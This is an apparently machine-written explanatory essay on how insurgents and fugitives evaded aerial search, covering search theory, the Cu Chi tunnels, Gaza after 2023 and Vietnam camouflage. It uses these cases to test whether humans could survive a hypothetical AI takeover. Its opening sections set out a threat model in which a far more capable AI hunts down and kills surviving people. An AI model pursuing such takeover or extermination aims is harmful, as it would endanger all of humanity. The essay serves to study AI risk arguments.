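# How insurgents and fugitives have escaped aerial search, and what that implies about hiding from a far more capable AI

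## What an aircraft or satellite must do to find a hidden person

Overhead search means looking for people, or traces of them, from aircraft, drones or satellites. Armies have hunted hidden enemies this way since the First World War, with mixed results. US aircraft flew for years over areas where the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents of South Vietnam, lived in tunnels. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, al-Qaeda fighters scattered into the Afghan mountains, and their leader, Osama bin Laden, evaded capture until US commandos killed him in Pakistan in 2011.

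These escapes also come up in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that a future AI system might try to kill everyone. One reply is that it would miss some people, because humans live all over the planet and determined people have shown that they can hide. The strength of that reply depends partly on what an aircraft or satellite must do to find someone, and on which of those steps a hider can disrupt. A hider here means a person or group that knows of the search and acts to escape it.

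### The steps of a search

A sensor first has to pass over the ground where the hider is. It then has to register a signature, which is anything the hider gives off or leaves behind, such as heat, smoke, tracks, dug soil, crops or radio signals. The searcher has to notice that something is there (detection) and then establish who or what it is (identification), which can be much harder. The searcher also needs a position accurate enough to send people or weapons to, and they have to arrive before the hider leaves.

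*JP 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' manual on selecting and attacking targets, divides the same work into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Operators detect a possible target in the find step and identify it in the fix step, when they turn their sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where. They then track it until the attack has had its effect. If they lose track of it, they will probably have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can do most of these steps by itself, almost at once.

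The search and response must be fast because the person may walk away before anyone can act on a sighting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) describes how commanders in the 1999 Kosovo campaign could divert a U-2 spy plane to a new spot, have analysts in California examine its pictures, and pass a target to strike aircraft through a command centre in Italy. At its fastest, this process took about 12 minutes, long enough for someone walking at 5 km/h to cover a kilometre.

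An attempt to find someone fails if any step fails. If there are five steps and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only about a third of the time. This favours the hider, who has to make only one step fail, but the searcher can try again.

### What the sensors register

Photography records reflected light, so it needs daylight and clear air. Cloud, smoke, leaves, roofs and camouflage netting all block its view. A standing person seen from above also fills only a pixel or two in a satellite picture with pixels 30 cm across. Photo interpreters therefore look mostly for what people leave on the land, such as paths, huts and garden plots.

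The infrared cameras searchers use at night detect heat. A body, an engine or a cooking fire stands out against cold ground, and freshly dug soil can show up because it warms and cools at a different rate from the soil around it. Thick cloud, dense forest canopy, a solid roof or a metre of earth blocks the heat. A body is also harder to pick out when the ground is about as warm as skin, as on a desert afternoon.

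Radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works in the dark and through cloud. By 2000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American Lacrosse satellites were making detailed radar images of cloud-covered ground, and the Joint STARS aircraft was following vehicles across an area the size of southern Iraq. Metal and steady movement give strong echoes, but a person on foot gives a weak one that is easily lost among those from rocks and vegetation. Leaves scatter the short wavelengths that make sharp images, while longer wavelengths get through foliage but show less detail. Mountains also block the pulses, leaving areas behind them that the radar cannot see. In 2000 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Michael Ryan, had a laboratory working on a programme he called Things Under Trees, and he thought his crews would soon be able to see camouflaged tanks. A man with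 a rifle is much harder to find under a tree than a tank, which contains tens of tonnes of metal.

Radio direction finding measures the bearing from which a transmission arrives. Bearings taken from two or more places cross at the transmitter. The method works in darkness and through cloud, and forest hinders it less than it hinders a camera. Hills between transmitter and receiver can weaken or bend the signal, and short, faint transmissions are hard to measure. A device that isn't transmitting can't be found this way. Even an exact location is only that of the radio or telephone, which its owner may have handed to somebody else.

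Persistent surveillance means watching the same place continuously instead of photographing it from time to time. A drone circling over a house with a video camera can record who arrives, when they leave and where they go next, so people's habits can help identify them. The camera has the same weaknesses as the light or heat sensor inside it. It also covers little ground at useful magnification, and a person or software must review every hour of video. These drones are most useful to a searcher who already has a reason to watch a particular house.

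### How much ground a search covers

The mathematics of searching comes from the Second World War, when the US Navy needed an efficient way to hunt submarines. It put the problem to a group of scientists that included the mathematician Bernard Koopman. They had the basic concepts in place by the spring of 1942, according to Richardson, in *Search Theory*. Koopman's best-known result gives the chance of finding something by flying about at random over the area that contains it:

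P = 1 − exp(−WvT/A)

P is the probability that the search detects the target. W is the sweep width, v is the aircraft's speed, T is the time it spends over the search area, and A is the size of that area. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Sweep width is the width of the strip in which a flawless sensor would find as many targets as the real sensor does. It differs from the width of the strip that the crew can see. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for people who plan rescues at sea, gives the example of a sensor that reaches twice as far as another but detects only half of what it passes, so the two have the same sweep width.

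Koopman derived the formula by assuming that the target was equally likely to be anywhere in the area, that separate stretches of the aircraft's path lay at random relative to each other, and that the sensor always detected the target within a distance W/2 on either side of the path and never beyond. If the path, which has length vT, is divided into n equal pieces, each piece sweeps an area of WvT/n, so its chance of detecting the target is WvT/(nA). The chance that all n pieces miss is (1 − WvT/(nA)) raised to the power n, which approaches exp(−WvT/A) as n grows. Subtracting this from one gives the formula.

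An aircraft with a sweep width of 0.2 km that flies at 100 km/h for ten hours covers 1,000 km and sweeps 200 km², a fifth of a 1,000 km² search area. The formula gives it a chance of 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, of finding the person. The chance is below 20% because the aircraft flies over some ground more than once. Each further hour adds less than the one before. The aircraft needs about 115 hours for a 90% chance and another 115 for 99%.

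No real aircraft meets Koopman's assumptions. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, showed that the derivation needs points on the path to be independent of each other however close together they are, which an aircraft could manage only by jumping from place to place. When he replaced the jumps with continuous random motion along a line, the chance of detection at first rose with the square root of time, rather than in proportion to time as in Koopman's formula. The U.S. Coast Guard still uses the formula as a baseline and as a fair estimate of how a planned search performs once wind, navigation errors and distractions have disturbed it. In the example, a perfect sensor flown in perfect parallel strips would be certain to succeed after 50 hours, while random flying would have a 63% chance.

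A hider wants W to be as small as possible. According to the Coast Guard, the factors that affect W in a visual search include the object's size and colour, its contrast with the surroundings, haze, vegetation, the observer's fatigue, and flares, smoke or dye. A shipwrecked sailor uses flares to increase W, while a hider might lie still under leaves to reduce it. If that cuts W to a tenth, the ten-hour search above has a 2% chance of success. A heat camera flying over a deep tunnel with no warm opening has a W of zero, so P is zero however long the aircraft stays up.

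As long as W is above zero, a longer search is more likely to succeed. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), a mathematical paper on searches for stationary targets, proves that the true chance of success under an optimal plan approaches certainty as search time grows indefinitely. Getting close to certainty can take a long time, but even a searcher with an independent 1% chance each day has a 97% chance of finding the hider within a year. To have even odds of lasting ten years, a hider must keep the daily chance down to about one in 5,000.

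Hardly anyone could stay hidden through years of heavy search by luck if each search had an independent chance of finding them. The Coast Guard combines a search that detects 60% of targets with a second that detects 70% by multiplying the chances of failure, 0.4 × 0.3, which leaves 12% undetected. This multiplication is valid only if the second search can succeed where the first failed. A roof that hid a man from a camera on Monday will hide him from the same camera on Tuesday, so the second flight adds nothing. When someone does stay hidden for years, it is more likely that something blocked the sensors every time or that the searchers were looking in the wrong place.

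### False alarms and cues

Detecting more objects does not help a search much if most of them are false alarms, meaning detections of something other than what is sought. Suppose an area holds 20 hiding places and 5,000 other warm objects, such as cattle, cooking fires, farmhouses and sun-heated rocks. A heat sensor that flags 80% of the hiding places and only 2% of the other objects produces 16 true detections and 100 false alarms. About one flag in seven is a hiding place, and the flags alone do not show which.

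Somebody has to check all 116 possible hiding places. If each takes a day, one patrol will need almost four months, long enough for the people in the real ones to leave. Checking photographs is quicker but still takes trained people, and US forces in Vietnam were short of photo interpreters.

Finding more of the hiding places can help less than reducing false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% adds four true detections but leaves all 100 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% leaves only five, so most of the flagged places are real hiding places. General Ryan had something like this in mind when he spoke of overlaying a satellite photograph, an electronic intercept, drone video and a radar picture. If two sensors each have the original error rates and err independently, an analyst who follows up only the places both have flagged keeps about 13 of the 20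 hiding places and has two false alarms. The errors may not be independent, because a shepherd's hut with a fire in it can look like a guerrilla's hut in every wavelength.

How easy a target is to identify depends on what it resembles. The International Ice Patrol, which warns ships of icebergs, uses an airborne radar that detects both ships and ice. Its operators pass over the same water twice and work out each object's course and speed, which lets them tell ships from icebergs without having to see either. An insurgent who farms by day is harder to pick out this way because he moves like other farmers. A hider can also create false alarms. After the Kosovo campaign, experts had to visit the sites of NATO's strikes to establish whether the aircraft had hit Serbian vehicles or decoys.

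The easiest solution is often a cue, which is information from another source about where to look. It may come from people such as informants, prisoners, defectors and agents (human intelligence), or from intercepted messages or located transmitters (signals intelligence). Suppose a prisoner names a valley that contains 10 of the 20 hiding places but only 100 of the 5,000 other warm objects. The same sensor now gives eight true detections and two false alarms. The search is also faster. If the valley covers 20 of the 1,000 km², the aircraft in the earlier example has a 63% chance of finding a given hider there in one hour, compared with 18% in ten hours over the whole area.

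All of this assumes that the prisoner told the truth. The U.S. Coast Guard calculates a search's chance of success by multiplying the chance that the target is in the search area by the chance of detecting it if it is there. If there is a 75% chance that the target is in the area, the two searches that together detect 88% of targets succeed 66% of the time, and more flights over the same area cannot raise that above 75%. The Coast Guard also advises planners to ask whether they are looking in the right place if a search should have succeeded by now but has not.

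American commanders have tended to write as though their sensors needed no cue about where to look. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that within the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the Earth. Four years later his successor, Ryan, thought this was in a sense already true, because the full weight of American sensors, turned on a particular area, could find anything of significance there. But someone must first choose the area, and Fogleman's prediction doesn't cover people who keep still or go underground. Brigadier General David Deptula, who had commanded the air patrols over northern Iraq, acknowledged to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force generally pointed its sensors where other intelligence directed it. He wanted a system that would produce its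 own cues by watching everywhere all the time, learning what was routine and picking out departures from it, but he placed it well into the future.

### The argument from the fugitives

Forecasters have argued against extinction by AI on the grounds that killing everybody would be difficult. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and experienced forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes, counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explanatory page by a team of AI safety specialists and volunteers, quotes a participant who said the difficulty of getting below that number was perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI. The argument is usually about dispersal. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes how Michael Vermeer's team at the RAND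 Corporation set out to test the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and spread out for an AI to wipe out.

Distance protects people from a bomb or a plague that nobody has aimed at them. It may not protect them from a searcher. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's review of the results, offers this as a possible reason why participants rated AI the likeliest cause of literal extinction: it could hunt the survivors down. Anyone who still expects survivors therefore needs to show that people can hide from something that is looking for them, and that is where the tunnels and the mountains come in. The searcher in question is a far more capable AI, a hypothetical system that surpasses human organisations at planning, analysis and engineering and controls machines in the physical world. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

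1. Hunted people have repeatedly escaped the most intensive overhead search of their day.
2. What defeated those searches would also defeat a far more capable AI.
3. Survivors of an AI attack could hide as those people did.
4. An AI could kill them only by finding them.

Therefore some people would survive.

The conclusion requires only five thousand survivors, about one in 1.6 million of the people now alive, so it could hold even if hiding failed for almost everyone who tried it. But the argument needs all four premises to be true. The first is a matter of historical record, though it depends on what "escaped" means. A man whom no aircraft ever detects, but whom an informer gives away in the tenth year, has escaped the aerial search and been caught anyway. The second depends on why each search failed. A better organisation could fix a shortage of interpreters, but better organisation alone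 would not remove the limit set by a metre of earth over a warm body. The third and fourth concern what the survivors would have to live on, who would be left to help them, and whether an attacker would need to know where they were.

Sections 2 to 6 test the first premise by looking at tunnels, forests, mountains and crowded cities, and then at how searchers finally caught their targets. Section 7 covers the second premise, and section 8 covers the last two.

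## Hiding underground: the Viet Cong tunnels and Gaza

Soil hides people from aircraft better than leaves or a roof, because it stops most radar as well as light and heat. People in a tunnel reveal themselves only at its entrances and air holes, or through what they send up, such as smoke and dug earth. The Viet Cong northwest of Saigon in the 1960s and Hamas in Gaza after October 2023 both hid this way under heavy surveillance, from enemies who knew roughly where they were.

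### How the Viet Cong built and hid their tunnels

Communist guerrillas began digging around Cu Chi, a district about 40 km from Saigon, in the 1940s, while fighting the French. Nobody drew up an overall plan, according to *The Tunnels of Cu Chi*, university lecture slides by Almodovar and Rogers that rely heavily on a 1985 book by the journalists Tom Mangold and John Penycate. Villagers and fighters added passages as they needed them, and dug faster once American aircraft and artillery made the surface more dangerous. The network extended into the Iron Triangle, a Viet Cong stronghold of about 100 km² near Cu Chi.

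The soil made the tunnels possible. Olson, an American army veteran who studied it decades later, found that iron had washed out of the top 1.5 m and collected in the clay below, where it acted as cement. The diggers worked in the monsoon, when the upper soil was soft. The walls dried almost as hard as concrete, stood without props or lining, and could withstand nearby explosions.

Two people usually took turns digging while two or three others carried the earth away. Almodovar and Rogers put the normal rate at about a cubic metre per person per day. Passages were 0.8 to 1.2 m wide and 0.8 to 1.8 m high, lay under at least 1.5 m of earth, and zigzagged so that neither a blast nor gunfire could travel far along them. Some complexes had four levels, with trapdoors between them. Water-filled bends about every 100 m stopped gas from spreading.

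Published lengths for the network vary. Almodovar and Rogers give 200 km, and the American popular history website HistoryNet gives more than 240 km. The South China Morning Post's review of Mangold and Penycate's book, *The Tunnels of Cu Chi*, gives 320 km, and the Australian government's *Clearing Vietcong tunnels during the Vietnam War*, on its Anzac Portal, gives 400 km. Some popular accounts claim the Viet Cong had tens of thousands of miles of tunnel across South Vietnam, without identifying who measured them. Olson's figure of about 250 km is the best supported, since it comes from a study of the tunnels themselves and two of the other estimates are close to it. The Cambodian border is less than 100 km from Saigon, so Olson's figure must include side branches.

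Digging a passage 250 km long, 1 m wide and 1.3 m high produces 325,000 m³ of earth. A thousand people each moving a cubic metre a day could dig that in under a year, but they would have to put the earth where it would not be noticed from the air. The diggers poured it into streams, spread it in potato furrows, packed it under houses and built it into the banks of trenches.

They took similar care over the openings. A typical trapdoor was made of two layers of thin boards with a nylon sheet glued between them, under a coat of sponge rubber and wax that felt like ground underfoot. People covered doors that opened onto the surface with dead leaves, which they replaced every three days. Others put doors in pigsties, which American soldiers were unlikely to search thoroughly. Air holes ran up at a slant to keep out the rain. Cooks used a stove named after Hoang Cam, an army cook from the war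 against the French. Long covered trenches carried its smoke away and let it cool, so that it seeped out of the ground as a thin haze instead of rising in a column.

These measures hid the tunnels better than the bunkers, trenches, foxholes, paths and rice fields around them, which aircraft could still see. During the American offensive of January 1967, pilots and observers reported many bunkers, foxholes and even tunnels but few if any people, according to the Department of the Army's *Combat After Action Report* (1968). Overhead search could show that the Viet Cong used an area, but it seldom showed whether they were there at the time, or where.

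### Operation Crimp, January 1966

American commanders believed that the headquarters directing Viet Cong operations around Saigon was in the Ho Bo Woods, just west of the Iron Triangle. HistoryNet reports that agents, prisoners and aerial reconnaissance had narrowed the location to about 31 km² of jungle and marsh. On 8 January 1966, after artillery fire and strikes by B-52 bombers, about 8,000 American and Australian troops went in to destroy the headquarters.

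Accounts differ on whether they expected tunnels. Williams, in *Vietnam*, writes that the planners believed the headquarters was underground. According to the Anzac Portal, the troops had no idea the tunnels existed, and the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 30—January 5*, an official American history page, also describes the underground base as a discovery. Even if some planners suspected a buried headquarters, the troops lacked the training and equipment to fight through a network of that size. The US military's attitude was part of the problem. It tended to think of the tunnels as a nuisance that small groups used to slip away, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Tunnels of Cu Chi*, another review of Mangold and Penycate's book.

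The reconnaissance flights and bombing warned the Viet Cong that troops were coming. According to the Anzac Portal, they knew from experience that an offensive would follow. Two of their battalions withdrew. Others stayed and harassed the troops with snipers and booby traps, then disappeared. After three days the Australians had covered their whole area, taken casualties from people they almost never saw, and concluded that the enemy was underground.

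One reconnaissance flight did help. Hours before the landing, Major John Essex-Clarke, the Australian battalion's operations officer, flew over the chosen site, saw how little cover it had and suspected a defended position nearby. His commanders moved the landing. The Viet Cong had a hidden position at the original site, and an Australian engineer officer later said the change almost certainly saved hundreds of lives.

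The troops found some of the entrances by accident. An American sergeant, Stewart Green, sat on a nail that turned out to be part of a trapdoor. He took a squad nearly a mile into the passages, met about 30 Viet Cong in an underground dispensary and fought his way out. His superiors then blew smoke into the hole, revealing other entrances and bunkers where it came up.

Soldiers who went into the tunnels became known as tunnel rats. Most were untrained volunteers who carried little more than a pistol, a knife, a compass, a flashlight and a radio, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of August 13*, though two American divisions later formed specialised tunnel units. One Australian engineer got stuck in a trapdoor and suffocated before his comrades could free him.

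After six days the American commander, Major General Jonathan Seaman, decided he had too few men to explore the whole complex, and the force left. The Anzac Portal says the troops had uncovered nearly 2 km of tunnels and chambers, whereas HistoryNet credits the Australians alone with more than 16 km. Those lengths are between 1% and 6% of a 250 km network. The Vietnam War Commemoration counts about 130 Viet Cong killed or captured and says most of the Viet Cong in the area escaped. HistoryNet, quoting the operation's own history, gives 128 killed and 92 captured.

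The raid's most valuable result was the documents it captured. Estimates range from 7,500 documents and maps, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration, to 1.5 million documents, according to *Operation CRIMP Nets Trove of Documents (14 JAN 1966)* by the US Army intelligence historian Stewart (2024). The larger estimate comes from Sedgwick Tourison, a sergeant who helped process them. As he mapped where each batch of papers and prisoners had come from, Tourison realised that the army's previous beliefs about the Viet Cong in the region were completely out of date. The documents named Viet Cong agents and Communist Party members whom no camera could have identified.

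### Operation Cedar Falls, January 1967

The Americans returned a year later with about 30,000 troops, including South Vietnamese units, and a better idea of where to look. Intelligence officers had plotted contacts with the enemy, agents' reports, photographs and radio bearings on transparent sheets, then stacked the sheets on a map to see where the marks clustered. Martin (2017), in *III Corps War, January-June 1967*, writes that this work identified 177 suspected sites in one regiment's part of the Iron Triangle, and that 158 of them were within 500 m of the reported spot, at an average distance of 200 m. A circle with a 200 m radius covers about 0.13 km², compared with 100 km² for the whole triangle. Martin's article lists no sources, so the figures need some caution.

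Radio direction finding contributed a lot to this. Aircraft fixed the positions of 574 targets in 16 days, and ground forces had an immediate interest in 362 of them. But these fixes could mislead, because the enemy sometimes kept a transmitter well away from the headquarters it served, according to *Analysis of Tactical Intelligence Experience in Southeast Asia* (Johnson, Joyce and colleagues, 1974), a study for the Pentagon's research agency. The study also found that American units in jungle seldom knew in advance where enemy base camps were, so the precise intelligence for Cedar Falls was unusual. Its evidence on ground operations comes mainly from the early part of the American war.

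Once the troops were on the ground, they relied heavily on what people told them. The 173rd Airborne Brigade's report, printed in the Department of the Army's collection, attributes a large share of the supplies and installations found in its area directly to agents' reports, reconnaissance and interrogation. Citizendium, an online encyclopaedia citing the US Army's official history, lists 280 prisoners and 540 defectors, compared with just over 700 Viet Cong killed. A defector who had lived in a tunnel could lead soldiers to its entrance.

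The soldiers also had their own ways to find openings. Scout dogs, trained to signal silently when they sensed a stranger, located tunnels and rice stores. Engineers stripped the vegetation with bulldozers. Some units dragged trees behind armoured vehicles to leave a smooth strip of dust, then checked it in the morning for the footprints of people who had come out at night. A turbine weighing about 360 kg blew smoke down any known entrance while observers marked where the smoke came out. All these methods required soldiers to hold the ground for days.

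The troops emptied the village of Ben Suc, razed it and found storerooms, a medical centre and workshops underneath. They also found 492,553 pages of documents by Martin's count, and Almodovar and Rogers likewise put the documents at about half a million. Sources disagree about which headquarters the troops found. Martin writes that they destroyed all the major installations of the regional headquarters they were after. Almodovar and Rogers say the troops missed it and captured a different one, which directed operations in the Saigon area.

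Cedar Falls did not catch most of the fighters. Seaman believed that Viet Cong agents had penetrated several South Vietnamese headquarters, and according to HistoryNet he kept the plan from some of his allies until the day before. Many Viet Cong still got away, and others hid underground. They usually had more warning, because many of the Vietnamese who worked at the American base in Cu Chi passed on what they learned, often a few hours or days before an attack. Within months of the operation, communist troops were back in the Iron Triangle, and in early 1968 they used the tunnels as a base for their assault on Saigon in the Tet Offensive.

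### What bombing did to the tunnels

Bombing alone achieved little at first. The CIA's *Analysis of ARC LIGHT Program by Target Zone* covers 32 B-52 missions that the Air Force flew between July and October 1965. Of the missions that analysts judged to have had little or no result, eleven had targeted places that the Americans only suspected were Viet Cong strongholds.

Explosives inside the tunnels were not much more effective. In the dry season the hardened clay withstood charges of 18 kg, and when a charge worked it usually wrecked only the top level, which the Viet Cong could dig out after the soldiers left. When soldiers flooded the tunnels, the water drained into the clay in the dry season, and fairly watertight trapdoors held it back in the wet season. Tear gas cleared after about a week.

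In 1969 and 1970 B-52s dropped bombs with delayed fuses, which went deep into the earth before they exploded. Almodovar and Rogers write that this finished the tunnels for good, and according to the Anzac Portal it made them uninhabitable. Olson writes more cautiously that it destroyed many of them. By then the Viet Cong had lost heavily in the Tet Offensive, the North Vietnamese army had taken over more of the fighting, and the tunnels mattered less. The tunnels had remained useful for about three years after American troops first crawled into them.

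The bomber crews could attack without finding a single entrance or person, as long as they knew the district and their commanders were willing to destroy whatever was in it. Earlier operations had removed much of the population and turned parts of the area into zones where pilots could attack at will.

### What hiding cost the people in the tunnels

HistoryNet cites a report that some people lived underground, on and off, for as long as six months at a time. They still depended on the surface. Fighters often spent the day below and came out at night to collect supplies, tend crops or attack. Villagers grew rice for them and did much of the digging. Vo Thi Mo, who grew up in Cu Chi, started helping to build the tunnels at 13, according to an essay that Almendron (2017) republished.

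Air, food and clean water ran short in the tunnels. The most widely repeated figures for disease come from a captured Viet Cong report, which is said to have found malaria in half of a unit at any one time and serious intestinal parasites in everyone. The source for this is poor. It is a reader's comment on *Livingroom in the underground*, a page on the photo-sharing site fotocommunity, and it does not identify the report. Widespread disease is plausible, though, because people lived close together in damp passages full of mosquitoes.

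According to the Anzac Portal, only four of the 300 Viet Cong who defended the tunnels when Crimp began survived the war. If that is right, an average of more than a third of those still alive died each year between 1966 and 1975. The portal also cites a Vietnamese estimate of 12,000 dead in Cu Chi, including civilians, while other popular accounts give 45,000 for the defenders alone. None of these accounts explains its counting method or separates people who died in hiding from those who died attacking American troops. A group that only tried to stay hidden would probably have lost fewer people.

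### Gaza after October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. The attackers took 251 hostages to Gaza, a territory of 365 km² with more than two million inhabitants.

Israeli drones watched Gaza day and night. The United States acknowledged in early November that it was flying unarmed drones there to help find the hostages, and Britain announced its own surveillance flights a month later. Gaza was small enough that these flights gave nearly continuous coverage. If one drone could watch 4 km² at a time, about 90 in the air would have covered the whole territory. American commanders in Vietnam never came close to that density of surveillance.

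Israeli defence officials estimated in January 2024 that Hamas had between 560 and 720 km of tunnels, more than twice the length of the Cu Chi network. Nobody has independently measured them, although Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, claimed 500 km in 2021. Gaza's sandy soil needs more support than Cu Chi's clay, so the builders lined the passages with concrete. They put many entrances inside buildings, where drones cannot see them. A drone can see people enter and leave a building, but this does little to identify tunnel users in a crowded city, where almost everybody does the same.

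Israeli forces rescued eight hostages alive in two years, six of them from apartments and only one from a tunnel. They freed a soldier, Ori Megidish, in October 2023, two men from an apartment in Rafah in February 2024, and four people from two apartments in Nuseirat in June. In August, soldiers searching a tunnel found Qaid Farhan Alkadi, whose guards had left. Negotiations and unilateral releases by Hamas freed about 160 others.

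Surveillance did not always help hostages who wanted to be seen. In December 2023, three men who had escaped their captors in Gaza City hung out signs asking for help in Hebrew. By the Israeli military's account, a drone recorded the signs, but soldiers suspected a trap and did not identify the men as hostages. Troops shot all three a few days later, although one was carrying a white cloth. A month earlier, an air strike had killed a Hamas commander, Ahmed Ghandour, in a tunnel. Three hostages died there, and the military concluded in 2024 that its strike had very probably killed them. The military had not known the hostages were with him.

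Sinwar evaded the search for just over a year. In February 2024 the Israeli military published a video from a captured camera that showed him walking through a tunnel with his family a few days after the October attack. By then he had moved on. On 16 October 2024 soldiers from a school for squad commanders were patrolling the Tal al-Sultan district of Rafah when they ran into three armed men and opened fire. One of the men went alone into a damaged house. The soldiers flew a small drone inside, and it filmed a wounded man in an armchair, who threw a stick at it. They killed him without knowing who he was. The next day Israeli authorities confirmed that he was Sinwar from his teeth, fingerprints and DNA, which were on file from his two decades in Israeli prisons.

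The meeting was partly chance. The military had information that senior Hamas figures were in that part of Rafah, and it said that months of pressure had driven Sinwar from one hiding place to another. But the patrol was not looking for him in that house, and aircraft had not spotted him in a year of watching.

Searches alone continued to yield little. Hamas freed the last 20 living hostages under a ceasefire in October 2025. The next month it returned the body of Hadar Goldin, an Israeli officer who had died in Rafah in 2014. By then Israeli troops had been in Rafah for well over a year. The Israeli military later showed journalists a tunnel where it said Hamas had kept the body. The tunnel was more than 7 km long and about 25 m deep, with some 80 rooms. In January 2026 Israeli forces recovered the last hostage's body from a cemetery in northern Gaza, where they had to examine many other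 bodies to identify it.

### How the two searches compare

American and Israeli forces both knew which area to search, but that was not enough. Aircraft could not reliably detect what was underground in either place, so the searchers depended on people and documents to locate the tunnels and on soldiers who could enter them. The hiders also depended on the surface for food, news and air, and they had neighbours who supplied or tolerated them.

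The American searches were short. Crimp lasted a week and Cedar Falls less than three, so the Viet Cong could wait them out or leave and return. Israeli ground troops stayed in Gaza, or kept coming back, for most of two years, and they wore down Hamas's leadership much further than the Americans had worn down the Viet Cong's. Continuous surveillance must have made it harder to move above ground, but it did not expose the tunnels, and Gaza's dense population made it less effective. American forces could clear the Iron Triangle of civilians, after which almost anyone moving there was a suspect. Israel ordered Gazans from one district to another, and fighters could move with the crowd.

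Hostages also limited what Israel could do underground. It bombed Gaza heavily, but it held back where it believed hostages were, and rushing a tunnel could get them killed. After the Nuseirat rescue, Hamas said it had given guards new instructions for what to do if soldiers approached. At the end of August 2024, troops found the bodies of six hostages in a tunnel in Rafah, about a kilometre from where they had found Alkadi. Their captors had shot them a day or two before.

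Tunnels protected fighters much less when there were no hostages to shield them and no friendly population above. After the ceasefire of October 2025, about 200 Hamas fighters, by American and Israeli estimates, remained in tunnels under a part of Rafah that Israel held and had emptied of residents. They could not get supplies or leave unseen. By the end of November, the Israeli military said it had killed more than 40 there, some of them as they came out.

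## Hiding under forest: camouflage and photo interpretation in Southeast Asia

A forest canopy, unlike a layer of earth, has gaps, and the people under it light fires, wear paths to water and clear ground for crops. Many Viet Cong and North Vietnamese soldiers lived in camps of huts and dugouts among the trees while American aircraft photographed the forest from above. Photo interpreters found a great many of the camps but seldom the soldiers, who could walk away long before a picture reached anyone able to act on it.

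### Plotting every clue on one set of photographs

In mid-1964 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, ordered a campaign against the forest bases where the Viet Cong trained recruits and stored supplies. Pilots over these bases usually saw only trees. *A New Kind of Air Targeting*, an article by Tidwell in the CIA's in-house journal, describes how intelligence officers learned to find the bases. They kept recent black-and-white photographs of every area where the Viet Cong might be and used them as a base map. On it they plotted radio fixes, warm spots from infrared flights, places where ground fire had hit aircraft, pilots' sightings, and reports from agents and prisoners. An interpreter then re-examined the photograph of each marked spot for signs that had meant nothing before. He could also compare it with a newer photograph to see whether the ground or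 vegetation had changed.

Interpreters checked the photographs and other clues against each other. A radio fix gave the approximate location of a transmitter, and a photograph might show a path or roof nearby for pilots to aim at. Infrared flights recorded every warm object, and interpreters used photographs to rule out those with a peaceful explanation, such as a farmhouse. Because the people might move, infrared aircraft flew in the early evening, interpreters worked overnight, and bombers attacked at dawn.

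The first strike to use the method came on 13 November 1964, when ten South Vietnamese fighter-bombers hit a small base a few miles west of Saigon. American aircraft joined the campaign in large numbers the following February, and B-52s joined in June.

Tidwell admitted that, in theory, an interpreter who scanned every photograph as it arrived might have found the probable targets despite the camouflage. But the aircraft produced far more pictures than the trained interpreters could handle. If one interpreter can closely search 10 km² of forest in an eight-hour day, searching 2,000 km² would take 200 working days, by which time most of the pictures would be out of date. A radio fix accurate to 500 m would narrow the search to a circle of about 0.8 km², which the same person could search in under 40 minutes.

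More interpreters would not have found everything. Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed about fifty officers for their 1974 study, blamed the limits of photography on the workload, the difficulty of picking out camouflaged targets in heavy cover, and delay. An aircraft had to return to base and hand over its film before anyone could look at it. Ground commanders preferred snapshots that the crews of light observation aircraft took with hand-held cameras. These were less sharp but arrived sooner, and the crews flew over the same district so often that they noticed small changes. Section 7 considers how far software could remove the workload.

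Tidwell thought the November strike might mark the beginning of the decline of guerrilla wars in general. His evidence was thin. Prisoners spoke of fear and food shortages, and more Viet Cong were deserting, but the targets were too remote for troops to check most of the results, so reports of deaths relied on rumour. The CIA's review of the 1965 B-52 raids was much less encouraging. Tidwell also conceded that small groups of guerrillas could probably keep going even if the whole system of bases collapsed. Unlike large units, a few people trying only to stay alive would not need ammunition, training grounds or storehouses.

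They would still need food, and here his argument was stronger. He observed that the Viet Cong spent much of their time growing or collecting it, which tied them to one place. If they fled an attack, they lost the crop they would need later. Crops also need sunlight, so nobody can grow much under a closed canopy. Hill rice grown without fertiliser yields roughly a tonne per hectare, and someone who lives mainly on rice eats about 200 kg a year. A hundred people would therefore need about 20 hectares of clearings, or a square 450 m on a side.

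Food growing revealed people who had no outside supplies, but it was a weaker sign of those who did. Johnson and colleagues found that few of the larger units in South Vietnam lived entirely off their bases there. Most depended on supplies from the north, brought through Laos and Cambodia, and they rarely stayed in one place for more than a few days.

### What camouflage hid and what it gave away

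The communist forces worked hard to hide from photo interpreters. Puchalla's CIA survey of their methods, *Communist Defense Against Aerial Surveillance in Southeast Asia*, uses photographs that drones, low-flying jets and high-altitude U-2s had taken since 1964. Most of its examples come from North Vietnam, where bombing was heavy between 1965 and 1968.

He distinguished concealment, which uses cover that is already there, from camouflage, which adds something to disguise an object, such as netting, paint or cut branches. Decoys are imitations that draw attention or bombs away from the real thing. Dispersal makes an obvious target harder to destroy by splitting it up or duplicating it. After American aircraft began bombing North Vietnam's fuel depots in June 1966, the government replaced several large ones with more than 500 small stores. It buried some of the tanks in a cemetery, perhaps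 hoping that pilots would be unwilling to bomb graves.

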